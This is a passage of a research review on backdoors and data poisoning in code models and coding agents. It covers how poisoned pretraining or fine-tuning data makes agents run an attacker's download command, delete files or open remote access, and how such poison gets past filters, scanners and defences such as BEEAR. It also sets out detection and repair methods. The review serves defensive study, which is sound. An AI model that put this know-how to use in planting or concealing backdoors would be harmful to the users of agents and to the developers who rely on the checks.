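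Declarations were far more effective than demonstrations at planting the backdoor. With the path trigger, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command on 92.7% of test prompts after training on declarations and 3.2% after training on demonstrations. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations in post-training overwrite a learned response but not a learned fact. The demonstrations may also have failed to plant the backdoor during pretraining. The results can't distinguish between these explanations, because a model that has only been pretrained does not yet know the conversation format used in the tests, so even a successful backdoor may not show.

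With declarations, the path trigger's success rate across three training runs of the 4-billion-parameter model ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% immediately after pretraining, but from 83.8% to 97.7% after supervised fine-tuning. A developer could therefore test a downloaded base model with the exact trigger, see almost no effect, and then bring out the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on clean data.

Preference training barely changed the success rate. Reinforcement learning lowered it somewhat for the rare string, from 13.8% to 10.5% in the largest model, but did not lower it for the path trigger.

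Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoors. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. On the test tasks without a trigger, poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and agents trained without poison never produced it.

### What the 92.7% counts

A prompt counts towards the 92.7% if at least one of 32 attempts contains the command. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. It is a reasonable measure of the eventual danger, but the attack success rates in most of the earlier experiments count only one answer per input. The table gives both measures for agents trained on declarations, averaged over three runs.

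| Model | Path trigger, any of 32 | Path trigger, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

On a single attempt, the strongest attack succeeded about half the time, and the rare string seldom worked. The successes were concentrated in a minority of prompts. In one run with the rare string, 4.0% of single attempts succeeded. If all prompts had been equally susceptible, about 73% of them would have produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, but only 20.0% did.

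The researchers searched the agent's output for the command instead of waiting for an attack to finish. A language model checked a sample of these commands and judged that 98.5% of those produced with the path trigger, and 93.7% of those produced with the rare string, would have downloaded and run the script.

Attack success rose with model size for both triggers. Hu and colleagues expect models much larger than 4 billion parameters to be at least as vulnerable, though they could not afford to test one. They leave open whether an attacker could plant subtler behaviour in the same way, such as writing vulnerabilities suited to each program the agent edits. They tested a fixed command, whereas most attacks in earlier code-generation experiments aimed to make the model write insecure code.

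### How few documents are enough

Souly and colleagues trained models on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens and found that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly constant as models and datasets grow. With the same number of poisoned documents, the poisoning rate is about 43 times lower in the largest dataset than in the smallest, so a rate that seems negligible can still be enough. They saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

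The figure of 250 documents comes from a joint study by Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. That study tested a change in the text a model writes, which Hu and colleagues describe as a simpler payload than the command they tried to make agents produce. Hu and colleagues used 250 documents in five runs, covering both triggers and models of up to 4 billion parameters, and the finished agents never produced the command.

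The results were less consistent with larger numbers. The next table shows what happened when the researchers reduced the poison for the 4-billion-parameter model, using declarations and the rare string.

| Poisoned documents | Poisoning rate | Any of 32 attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

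With 2,500 documents, the command appeared for about 14 of 1,000 prompts. The attack is weak but probably real, since the same tasks without the trigger produced no commands. The higher figure at the lowest rate is presumably noise, because each row comes from a single training run.

Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the corpus predicts attack success well across models. In a run with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the attack succeeded 20.8% of the time with 50,000 poisoned documents in a corpus of 40 billion tokens. The same model averaged 4.0% with the full-sized corpus, even though there were ten times as many poisoned documents and they made up four times as large a share. Differences between training runs may explain much of this gap, but they also make it hard to name a safe number of surviving documents.

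### The recall a filter would need

Suppose, for the simpler text backdoor, that 250 documents are enough and that fewer are not. If the attacker plants N documents, a filter has to leave fewer than 250, which requires

recall > 1 − 250/N

The table applies this to larger attacks and shows how many documents would survive two imperfect filters. The 60% column is close to what Improta measured for the static analyser Semgrep on vulnerable Python code.

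| Documents planted | Recall needed | Left at 60% recall | Left at 99% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 200 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 75% | 400 | 10 |
| 2,500 | 90% | 1,000 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 4,000 | 100 |
| 50,000 | 99.5% | 20,000 | 500 |
| 500,000 | 99.95% | 200,000 | 5,000 |

An attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents to get past a filter has to plant 625 if the filter has 60% recall, and 25,000 if it has 99% recall. A filter therefore makes an attack harder without ruling it out, and how much it protects depends on how easily the attacker can publish another thousand documents. These figures may also be too high, because 250 documents worked in experiments and fewer might work too.

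Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need near-perfect recall, but their own figures for the rare string are more encouraging. A filter that removed 90% of the 500,000 documents would leave 50,000, and at that level the attack on the 4-billion-parameter agent fell from 20.0% to 0.8%. However, the 1.7-billion-parameter run is a reason not to rely on this result, and the researchers did not test the much stronger path trigger on the largest model at any level between 250 documents and the full amount.

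They did not test a data filter, so we can only infer how the earlier detectors would perform. Spectral signatures would probably fail. In the covariance example from the image tests, a gap of length 10 between the clean and poisoned means was enough when about 2% of the samples were poisoned. At 0.1%, the gap would have to be about 45, and at 0.0005%, more than 600. Removing near-copies would not help much, because each declaration combined one of 10,000 topics with one of 50 styles.

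A test that combines evidence across documents is more likely to work. Every declaration pointed to the same web address, and an unfamiliar address that appears in half a million documents on unrelated subjects should stand out. It would be hard to distinguish from the addresses of popular software, since many legitimate documents also include instructions to download and run that software. If the address appeared in only 2,500 documents, it could look much like that of an obscure but legitimate installer.

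False alarms would matter less, because if a filter wrongly flagged 1% of the files in The Stack v3, the developer would still have more than 43 billion left.

### Poisoned checkpoints

A developer can also inherit a backdoor from a checkpoint that someone else fine-tuned. Minnich and colleagues warn that a poisoned checkpoint can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code.

In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of attack by fine-tuning two open models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, on about 2,400 clean records of an agent solving coding tasks, plus poisoned ones. When the trigger appeared in something the agent read, the backdoored model deleted the user's files, leaked the commands the user typed or gave the attacker remote access to the machine.

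This attack needed a large share of poisoned data. With up to 10 poisoned records for every 100 clean ones, it never worked on repositories unlike those in the training data. It succeeded 33–63% of the time at 25 per 100 and 84–95% at 50 per 100. Because each poisoned record came with an extra clean counterpart, 50 per 100 is a poisoning rate of 25% in the sense used here.

The poisoned records were also conspicuous because they included written reasoning in which the agent openly acknowledged the trigger. When Syros and colleagues left that reasoning out, success on unfamiliar repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero in the larger one. Anyone who read a few dozen training records would probably have noticed something wrong, but the victim never sees them because the attacker fine-tunes the model privately and publishes only the weights.

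Testing the checkpoint may not reveal the backdoor either. In one version, the researchers made the attack depend on a tool that only one agent program offers. With the trigger present, the larger model carried out the attack 95.0% of the time in that program and never in another. A tester who used only the second program would have recorded an attack success rate of zero, even if users ran the model in the first.

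Some backdoors involve no poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons could make a capable agent act against its user, and reports that agents based on the most advanced models can spot the altered weights. This kind of inspection suits a small, abrupt edit. A backdoor learned in pretraining develops along with the rest of the model's weights, so there may be no comparable irregularity to find.

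### Repairing the model with trusted code

If retraining is too expensive, the developer can try to repair the model, for example by fine-pruning. The developer first runs trusted clean code through the model and removes the internal units that are seldom active, on the theory that some of them serve only the backdoor. Fine-tuning on the trusted code then restores some of the ability lost to pruning.

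Results for this defence are mixed. Rubel and colleagues found that it was the only one of their defences that offered much protection. Schuster and colleagues also tested it, and concluded that existing defences were largely ineffective. Both teams worked with small completion models, and neither tested whether a backdoor planted in a general-purpose model's pretraining data survives several stages of clean post-training.

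The method can remove units that show little activity on the trusted code but are needed for an unusual library or a rare programming language, and the fine-tuning that follows can restore only what the trusted code covers. A larger and more varied trusted set reduces this damage but is harder to check. If the trusted set contains the trigger, the backdoor's units will be active during the first step and survive, and fine-tuning may reinforce them.

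Fine-tuning on clean data without pruning is simpler, and most developers already do it, but there is little good evidence that it removes backdoors. The path backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents remained intact after training on 144,000 clean examples and two further stages. Syros and colleagues briefly trained their backdoored models with reinforcement learning on ordinary programming tasks. The attack success rate rose from 94.8% to 96.2% in the smaller model and fell from 84.1% to 83.8% in the larger one.

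This is probably because training corrects only behaviour that appears during training. If no example contains the trigger, the model never gives the attacker's answer, so training never penalises it. The extra training can also make a poisoned model more attractive. After reinforcement learning, the smaller poisoned model scored 35.6% on a benchmark of terminal tasks, compared with 31.0% for the original clean model. The comparison favours the poisoned model because the clean one had not received the same training, but someone choosing between two downloads would see only the scores.

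Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, some defences are designed to remove backdoors. One of them, BEEAR, looks for small changes to a model's internal vectors that cause unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite them. *Poison with Style* reports that its attack withstood both BEEAR and prefix tuning, which adds a short sequence of trained vectors to steer a model's output. The attack's trigger is the formatting style of the programmer's own code. A poisoned model with 32 billion parameters wrote code with poor input checks in up to 95% of cases when the style matched, and its scores on two standard programming benchmarks fell by less than six percentage points.

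The training data for that attack would have been much easier to clean than the finished model. The researchers built the poisoned samples from generated programs that CodeQL had flagged as vulnerable, so running CodeQL over the dataset should find most of them. But here too the attacker publishes only the model, so defenders can't scan the data.

### Scanning the finished model

A scanner looks for signs of a backdoor in a model's output, without needing the training data or the trigger. BAIT, a scanner for general language models, relies on a side effect of poisoning. If a prompt ends with the first token of the attacker's answer, a backdoored model tends to complete the rest, whatever the prompt was about. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary and looks for one that repeatedly leads to the same continuation.

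This approach can fail on code for two reasons. Benign code is full of fixed phrases, so a harmless token can also lead to identical continuations. After writing `month`, for instance, a model may list the months every time. Vulnerable code can also vary in its file names and variable names while keeping the same flaw. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* found that BAIT recovered the attacker's code from only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models, even when the researchers gave it the first token.

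The same paper introduces CodeScan, which works as follows:

1. The defender names a type of vulnerability and supplies harmless prompts for tasks in which it could occur.
2. CodeScan appends a candidate token to every prompt and collects the model's completions.
3. It converts the completions to syntax trees, strips out superficial differences such as names, and looks for a structure that keeps recurring.
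4. A language model checks whether that structure contains the named vulnerability. If it does, CodeScan reports the model as poisoned. Otherwise it moves on to the next token.

The researchers tested CodeScan on 117 models with up to 34 billion parameters, using four attacks, some with triggers and some without, and three types of vulnerability. CodeScan classified more than 97% of the models correctly, with an average F1 score of about 0.98, and ran 5.5 times as fast as the most effective alternative.

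These figures are far better than any data filter achieved on disguised poison, and the four attacks include CodeBreaker, which was designed to get past static analysers. One reason may be that, although the attacker can disguise the training samples, the finished model must eventually produce working vulnerable code.

CodeScan's main limitation is that the defender has to guess the type of vulnerability. A scan for cross-site scripting does not test for weak encryption. It is also unclear how the method would work on an agent whose backdoor is a shell command, since the command would not be a flaw in code the user requested. Scanning also takes a lot of computation. The Qwen3 vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, so a full search with ten prompts would require about 1.5 million completions for each type of vulnerability.

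Scanners, like data filters, can raise mostly false alarms when what they look for is rare. Suppose one in every 1,000 models on a download site has a backdoor, and a scanner catches all of them but wrongly flags 3% of clean models. It would raise about 30 false alarms for each real backdoor. Someone choosing among free models can pick another if one is flagged, but false alarms are much harder to tolerate for a company that has just spent months pretraining its own model.

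### Tracing a bad output to its source

Tracing starts from a completion that a user has reported as insecure, so the developer knows what to look for. Unlike outlier tests, it does not require the poisoned samples to be unusual. Gao and colleagues do this tracing with the help of a language model.

Having a model read every sample is practical for a fine-tuning set of 80,000 samples, the size that Gao and colleagues used. It is much less practical for pretraining data. Reading a token takes roughly a third of the computation that training on it does, so having a 4-billion-parameter model read its own 100-billion-token corpus once would take nearly 600 chip-hours. A text search could first reduce the number of documents to read. In Hu and colleagues' attack, searching for the attacker's web address would find the poisoned documents directly. A vulnerability with no fixed wording would be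 much harder to search for, and the results would also include accidental examples of the same flaw.

CodeScan could supply the starting point before there is a victim, because it recovers the vulnerable code along with its detection result. In either case, the developer gets a list of samples to delete from the next model's training data, but the current model keeps its backdoor until someone repairs or replaces it.

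For an agent already in use, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check the agent's actions than to guarantee clean data. The agent can run in a restricted environment with few privileges, and the software around it can require a person's approval before it downloads and runs anything. These controls work regardless of the trigger, because the attack does no harm until the command runs. They offer less protection against a model that writes subtly vulnerable code, which a user may accept and install without any suspicious command.

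## How code differs from images and natural language

Most of the detectors in the earlier experiments came from work on images or prose, and many of them did worse on code. One reason is that most code models have no fixed labels, so a detector has no ready-made groups to search for outliers. Programs are also easy to rewrite without changing what they do, and honest programmers write plenty of odd or insecure code. However, a defender can parse, analyse and run a program, which is impossible with a picture or a paragraph.

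| | Images | Natural language | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | One of a fixed set of labels | A label or free text | Sometimes a label, more often a name, summary or program |
| Vector to score | Usually one per picture, from a late layer | One for a classifier, many for a text generator | Many per function |
| Typical trigger | A few pixels or a faint pattern | A rare word, a sentence or a style | Dead code, changed names or a style |
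| Clean data | Fairly similar under each label | Varied in topic and wording | Repetitive in wording, varied in purpose and quality |
| Checks that need no trained model | Few | Spelling and grammar | Parsing, static analysis and tests |

### What labels make possible

An outlier test compares each sample with others that ought to resemble it, and in an image dataset the labels identify them. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, show how much a newer detector can do with labels. Their method, also called SCR, needs about 30 trusted pictures for each label:

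1. Train a model on the suspect dataset and record a vector for each picture.
2. Mix the vectors of the trusted pictures with the same label, in the proportions that come closest to the suspect picture's vector.
3. Subtract the mixture, which leaves the part of the vector that the trusted pictures cannot account for.
4. For each label, look for a direction in which many of these remainders shift together, and measure the strength of the shift.
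5. If the shift for one label is far stronger than for the others, delete the pictures with that label that lie further along it than trusted pictures normally do.

In 30 combinations of attack and dataset, SCR detected at least 98.2% of the poison. Its false positive rate averaged between 0.2% and 2.0% on the three datasets, and after retraining the attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time on average. SCR deleted nothing when the datasets contained no poison. By contrast, activation clustering deleted 49% of an unpoisoned set of Java functions in the CoProtector experiments.

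SCR depends heavily on comparing labels with one another. When Yang and colleagues skipped that comparison and cleaned every label, the average false positive rate rose to between 47% and 63%. A model that writes summaries or programs has no labels to compare, so its developer would have to find another way to choose trusted samples for each function.

Poisoned samples can still be detected when a model's output is open-ended. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B to answer questions, with 10% of the training samples poisoned. They scored each sample by its gradient, which describes how training on that sample would change the model's weights. The gradients of poisoned samples tended to spread over more directions. They detected all the poisoned samples this way, and none of the attacks worked on models trained on the remaining data. But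 they also deleted clean samples. On WebQA, one of the four question sets, the reported F1 scores imply that 42% to 46% of the deleted samples were clean.

Every poisoned answer in those attacks contained the same invitation to click a link, which was an unusually clear sign of poisoning. The vulnerable programs in Improta's dataset had no such feature in common.

### Text classifiers, where labels were not enough

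Yuan and colleagues say that detectors designed for images fail on code because images are continuous data and code is discrete. A pixel can become slightly redder, but a token is either present or absent. This can only be part of the explanation, since the vectors inside a model are continuous whatever the input.

Results from text classifiers help separate the possible causes, because their data is discrete but has labels. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, poisoned 20% of the training samples in four datasets, using rare words, a fixed sentence or an unusual sentence structure as the trigger. They compared the two 2018 tests with a simpler test for words that occur too often with one label.

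If p is a label's share of the whole dataset, and p̂ its share of the n samples that contain a particular word, the word's score is

z = (p̂ − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose half of all film reviews are negative. A word in 400 reviews, 390 of them negative, scores (0.975 − 0.5)/0.025 = 19. A word in only ten reviews, all negative, scores 3.2, because ten reviews could all be negative by chance. The defender deletes the samples in which the highest-scoring words appear with the label they are correlated with.

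| Test | Share of poison caught | Share of clean text deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 18.9–49.4% | 21.0–50.1% |
| Activation clustering, film reviews and question pairs | 68.5–100% | 3.6–14.6% |
| Activation clustering, offensive posts and news | 0–75.0% | 7.0–47.2% |
| Word and label correlation | 74.1–100% | 0–26.5% |

Spectral signatures did no better than chance. In all 12 combinations of dataset and trigger, they caught about the same share of the poison as they deleted of the clean text, within about two percentage points. The high poisoning rate may have contributed. In the news dataset, which has four labels, poison could have made up nearly half of the samples with the target label, about the share at which spectral signatures failed in Tamang's image experiments.

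The correlation test found most of the poison without training a model, but, like the label filter in DetBadCode, it depends on labels.

### Rewriting a program without changing what it does

A programmer can rename variables, reorder independent lines or replace one kind of loop with another without changing the program's results. An attacker can use any of these changes as a trigger, so a defender cannot detect the trigger by checking whether the code still works.

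One defense is to convert every program to a standard form before training. Renaming all local variables to neutral labels would erase triggers made of variable names, but names also help a model learn what a function is for. Removing dead code seems less harmful to learning, but no tool can find all of it.

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi tried clang on a branch that runs only if sin(x) < −2. A person can easily see that this branch never runs, since a sine is never below −1. Better software could recognise this case, but it would always miss others. If a tool could always tell whether a line can run, someone could put a line at the end of any program and use the tool to find out whether the program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide this.

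Compilers keep any code they cannot prove is dead, because deleting a line that matters would break the program. Someone cleaning training data could take more risks and remove every branch that never runs during testing. That would delete many dead-code triggers, but also much legitimate error handling, which rarely runs either.

### Honest code that resembles poison

Public code is repetitive enough for a 4-gram model to predict much of it, but it also includes rare idioms, old libraries, copied files and accidental vulnerabilities. An outlier test may flag the idioms, a search for repeated patterns may flag the copies, and static analysis may flag the vulnerabilities, though none of these is evidence of an attack.

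Some honest developers also plant patterns in training data. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a watermark that lets developers prove a model is theirs. It replaces some letters in the data with lookalikes from other alphabets. ONION's detection rate on this watermark was at most 7.8%, and spectral signatures did similarly badly. A rule that flags names containing letters from more than one alphabet would probably find many of the marks in code, but it could not distinguish an owner's marks from an attacker's.

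Code has the advantage of following rules that tools can check. A parser rejects broken syntax, static analysis finds known faults, and tests reveal functions that return wrong results. These checks restrict what an attacker can plant. A compiler, for example, would expose nearly all of the functions that CoProtector altered. But a function with a dead-code trigger passes the same tests as the original, and vulnerable code often works as intended. Semgrep missed about 40% of the vulnerable programs in Improta's tests, even though nobody had disguised them.

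### Backdoors with no attacker

A model can also acquire a backdoor from clean data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reported such natural backdoors in ordinary image models, including some triggered by small patches that change the model's answer.

Chen, Sun and colleagues reported the same phenomenon in code models in *Securing Code Understanding* (June 2026). They examined 44 combinations of model, task and target answer. For each, they used a search program to look for a variable or method name that would push the model towards the target answer when inserted into ordinary code.

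These natural triggers varied widely in strength. In defect detection, they changed an average of 68.1% of the relevant predictions by the model UniXcoder, 37.7% of CodeBERT's and 6.4% of CodeT5's. In summarisation and code repair, most worked less than 10% of the time.

Some triggers were plausible names. For the query "Read credentials from file", renaming the variable `path` to `filename` moved a function with a hardcoded secret key from sixth to second place in CodeBERT's search results. The name `filename` appears in 9,218 functions, or 3.66% of the Python dataset. Other triggers, such as `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice`, are unlikely to appear by accident.

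Chance associations in the data seem to be one cause. Using a score related to the one for text classifiers, Chen and colleagues found that `filename` occurs unusually often in functions whose descriptions contain "file". When they removed `filename` from a longer trigger, the code's average position in the search results fell from the top 31% to the top 41%. Removing other words from the triggers generally had less effect. Changing training settings such as the learning rate or the number of passes through the data made little difference.

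The natural triggers were also harder to see in the model's representations. In CodeBERT's last layer, an injected trigger moved a function's vector by 7.82 on average, compared with 2.82 for a natural trigger. Functions with natural triggers stayed mixed in with the others instead of forming a cluster.

The next table shows how often the natural triggers worked in defect detection before and after three defences. One of these, unlearning, continues training the model on samples that contain the discovered trigger, paired with the correct answer.

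| Model | No defence | Activation clustering | KillBadCode | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 37.7% | 23.6% | 43.6% | 1.9% |
| CodeT5 | 6.4% | 11.9% | 4.3% | 5.7% |
| UniXcoder | 68.1% | 28.7% | 62.5% | 1.2% |

The first two defences ran on data that contained no poison, so every sample they deleted was clean. Unlearning worked better, but it works only on triggers the search has already found. The search covers names but not program structure, because it improves a trigger through many small changes, and a partly altered loop may no longer be valid code.

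The defect detection figures may make natural backdoors look more serious than they are. Without any trigger, the three models were right only 60% to 66% of the time, so their answers were probably easy to overturn. Still, natural backdoors complicate any test of a retrained model. If a trigger still works after cleaning, the developer needs to know how often it would have worked on a model never trained on poisoned data.

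### Why every detector needs an assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues give a more general reason why a detector cannot rely on the data alone. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large image dataset, and left the labels correct. The trained model then tended to classify other pictures as cats when someone added a hat. A photographer who likes cats in hats could have produced much the same dataset. Even a model trained on the unaltered ImageNet can respond this way to a tennis ball, answering "tennis ball" when someone adds one to a picture.

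If an attacker and an honest photographer produce identical datasets, any detector that examines only the data must return the same result for both. Distinguishing an attack from an ordinary feature therefore requires an assumption about the clean data or the attacker.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that no detector can work against every possible attacker, unless the data can take only a very small number of values. Many detectors do still work against particular attacks. The next table lists what each kind of detector assumes.

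| Detector | Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Representation tests | Poisoned samples lie apart from clean ones inside the model | The two groups overlap, or the poison is too rare |
| Token tests | The trigger is unnatural or has an unusual effect on the model | The trigger consists of ordinary words |
| Word and label correlation | The trigger nearly always comes with one answer | Honest words follow the same pattern |
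| Static analysis | The planted code breaks a known rule | The flaw is new or disguised |
| Model scanning | The defender can name the type of vulnerability | The attacker chose another type |
| Tracing | Someone has reported a bad output | Nobody notices the harm |

Experiments on prose show that the assumption behind token tests can fail. *SCOUT* (2025) describes attacks on medical text that use normal medical terms as triggers, and finds that defences that look for odd language miss them. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the poisoned inputs were easier for GPT-2 to predict than the clean ones. A filter for unnatural text, set to flag 5% of clean samples, caught 2.8% of the poison in one test and none in another.

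The same study also tested flagging answers that were hard for the fine-tuned model to predict. On two of three tasks, every poisoned answer was easier to predict than every clean one. Flagging unusually easy answers would have separated the two groups perfectly on those tasks, but a defender would have needed to know in advance that the poisoned answers would be easier to predict.

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure strength by how much a model's predictions change when the training set contains one more example of the feature. To estimate this, they trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. In one test with 1.5% poison, the model correctly classified 20% of pictures containing the trigger with no defence and 85% after cleaning and retraining. Spectral signatures achieved 31%.

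Even this assumption failed at first in a test with 5% poison. Half of the dataset still contained so many marked pictures that adding another changed nothing, so the trigger's measured strength was almost zero. Training on random 30% samples solved the problem. Training so many networks is practical only when each is tiny, so the method in this form is impractical for a large code model.

### Separation can fail in images too

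Early image results suggested that poisoned and clean samples naturally separate inside a network. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a later version of the *Circumventing* paper mentioned earlier, tested whether an attacker who controls only some of the training data can prevent this separation. It compared six existing attacks on CIFAR-10 with two adaptive ones designed to make the groups overlap. Each attack used 150 images, or 0.3% of the training set, to plant the backdoor.

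| Detector | Poison caught, six existing attacks | Poison caught, two adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 53.8–98.0% | 10.0–13.3% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% |
| SCAn, another clustering test | 0–100% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4–100% | 0–6.9% |

After cleaning and retraining, one adaptive attack still succeeded 62% to 78% of the time, and the other 93% to 98%. Neither noticeably reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

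The overlap was partial. Qi and colleagues could still see a difference between the poisoned and clean pictures when they drew the best dividing line using what they knew about which pictures were poisoned. The attacks also became much easier to detect when the number of mislabelled pictures rose to 1,000.

SCR has since detected 98.6% of the poison from one of these adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate of 3.6%. That test used about 500 mislabelled pictures, which probably made detection easier. SPECTRE also did much better in that test, detecting 83.4% when the researchers supplied the target label and the number of poisoned pictures.
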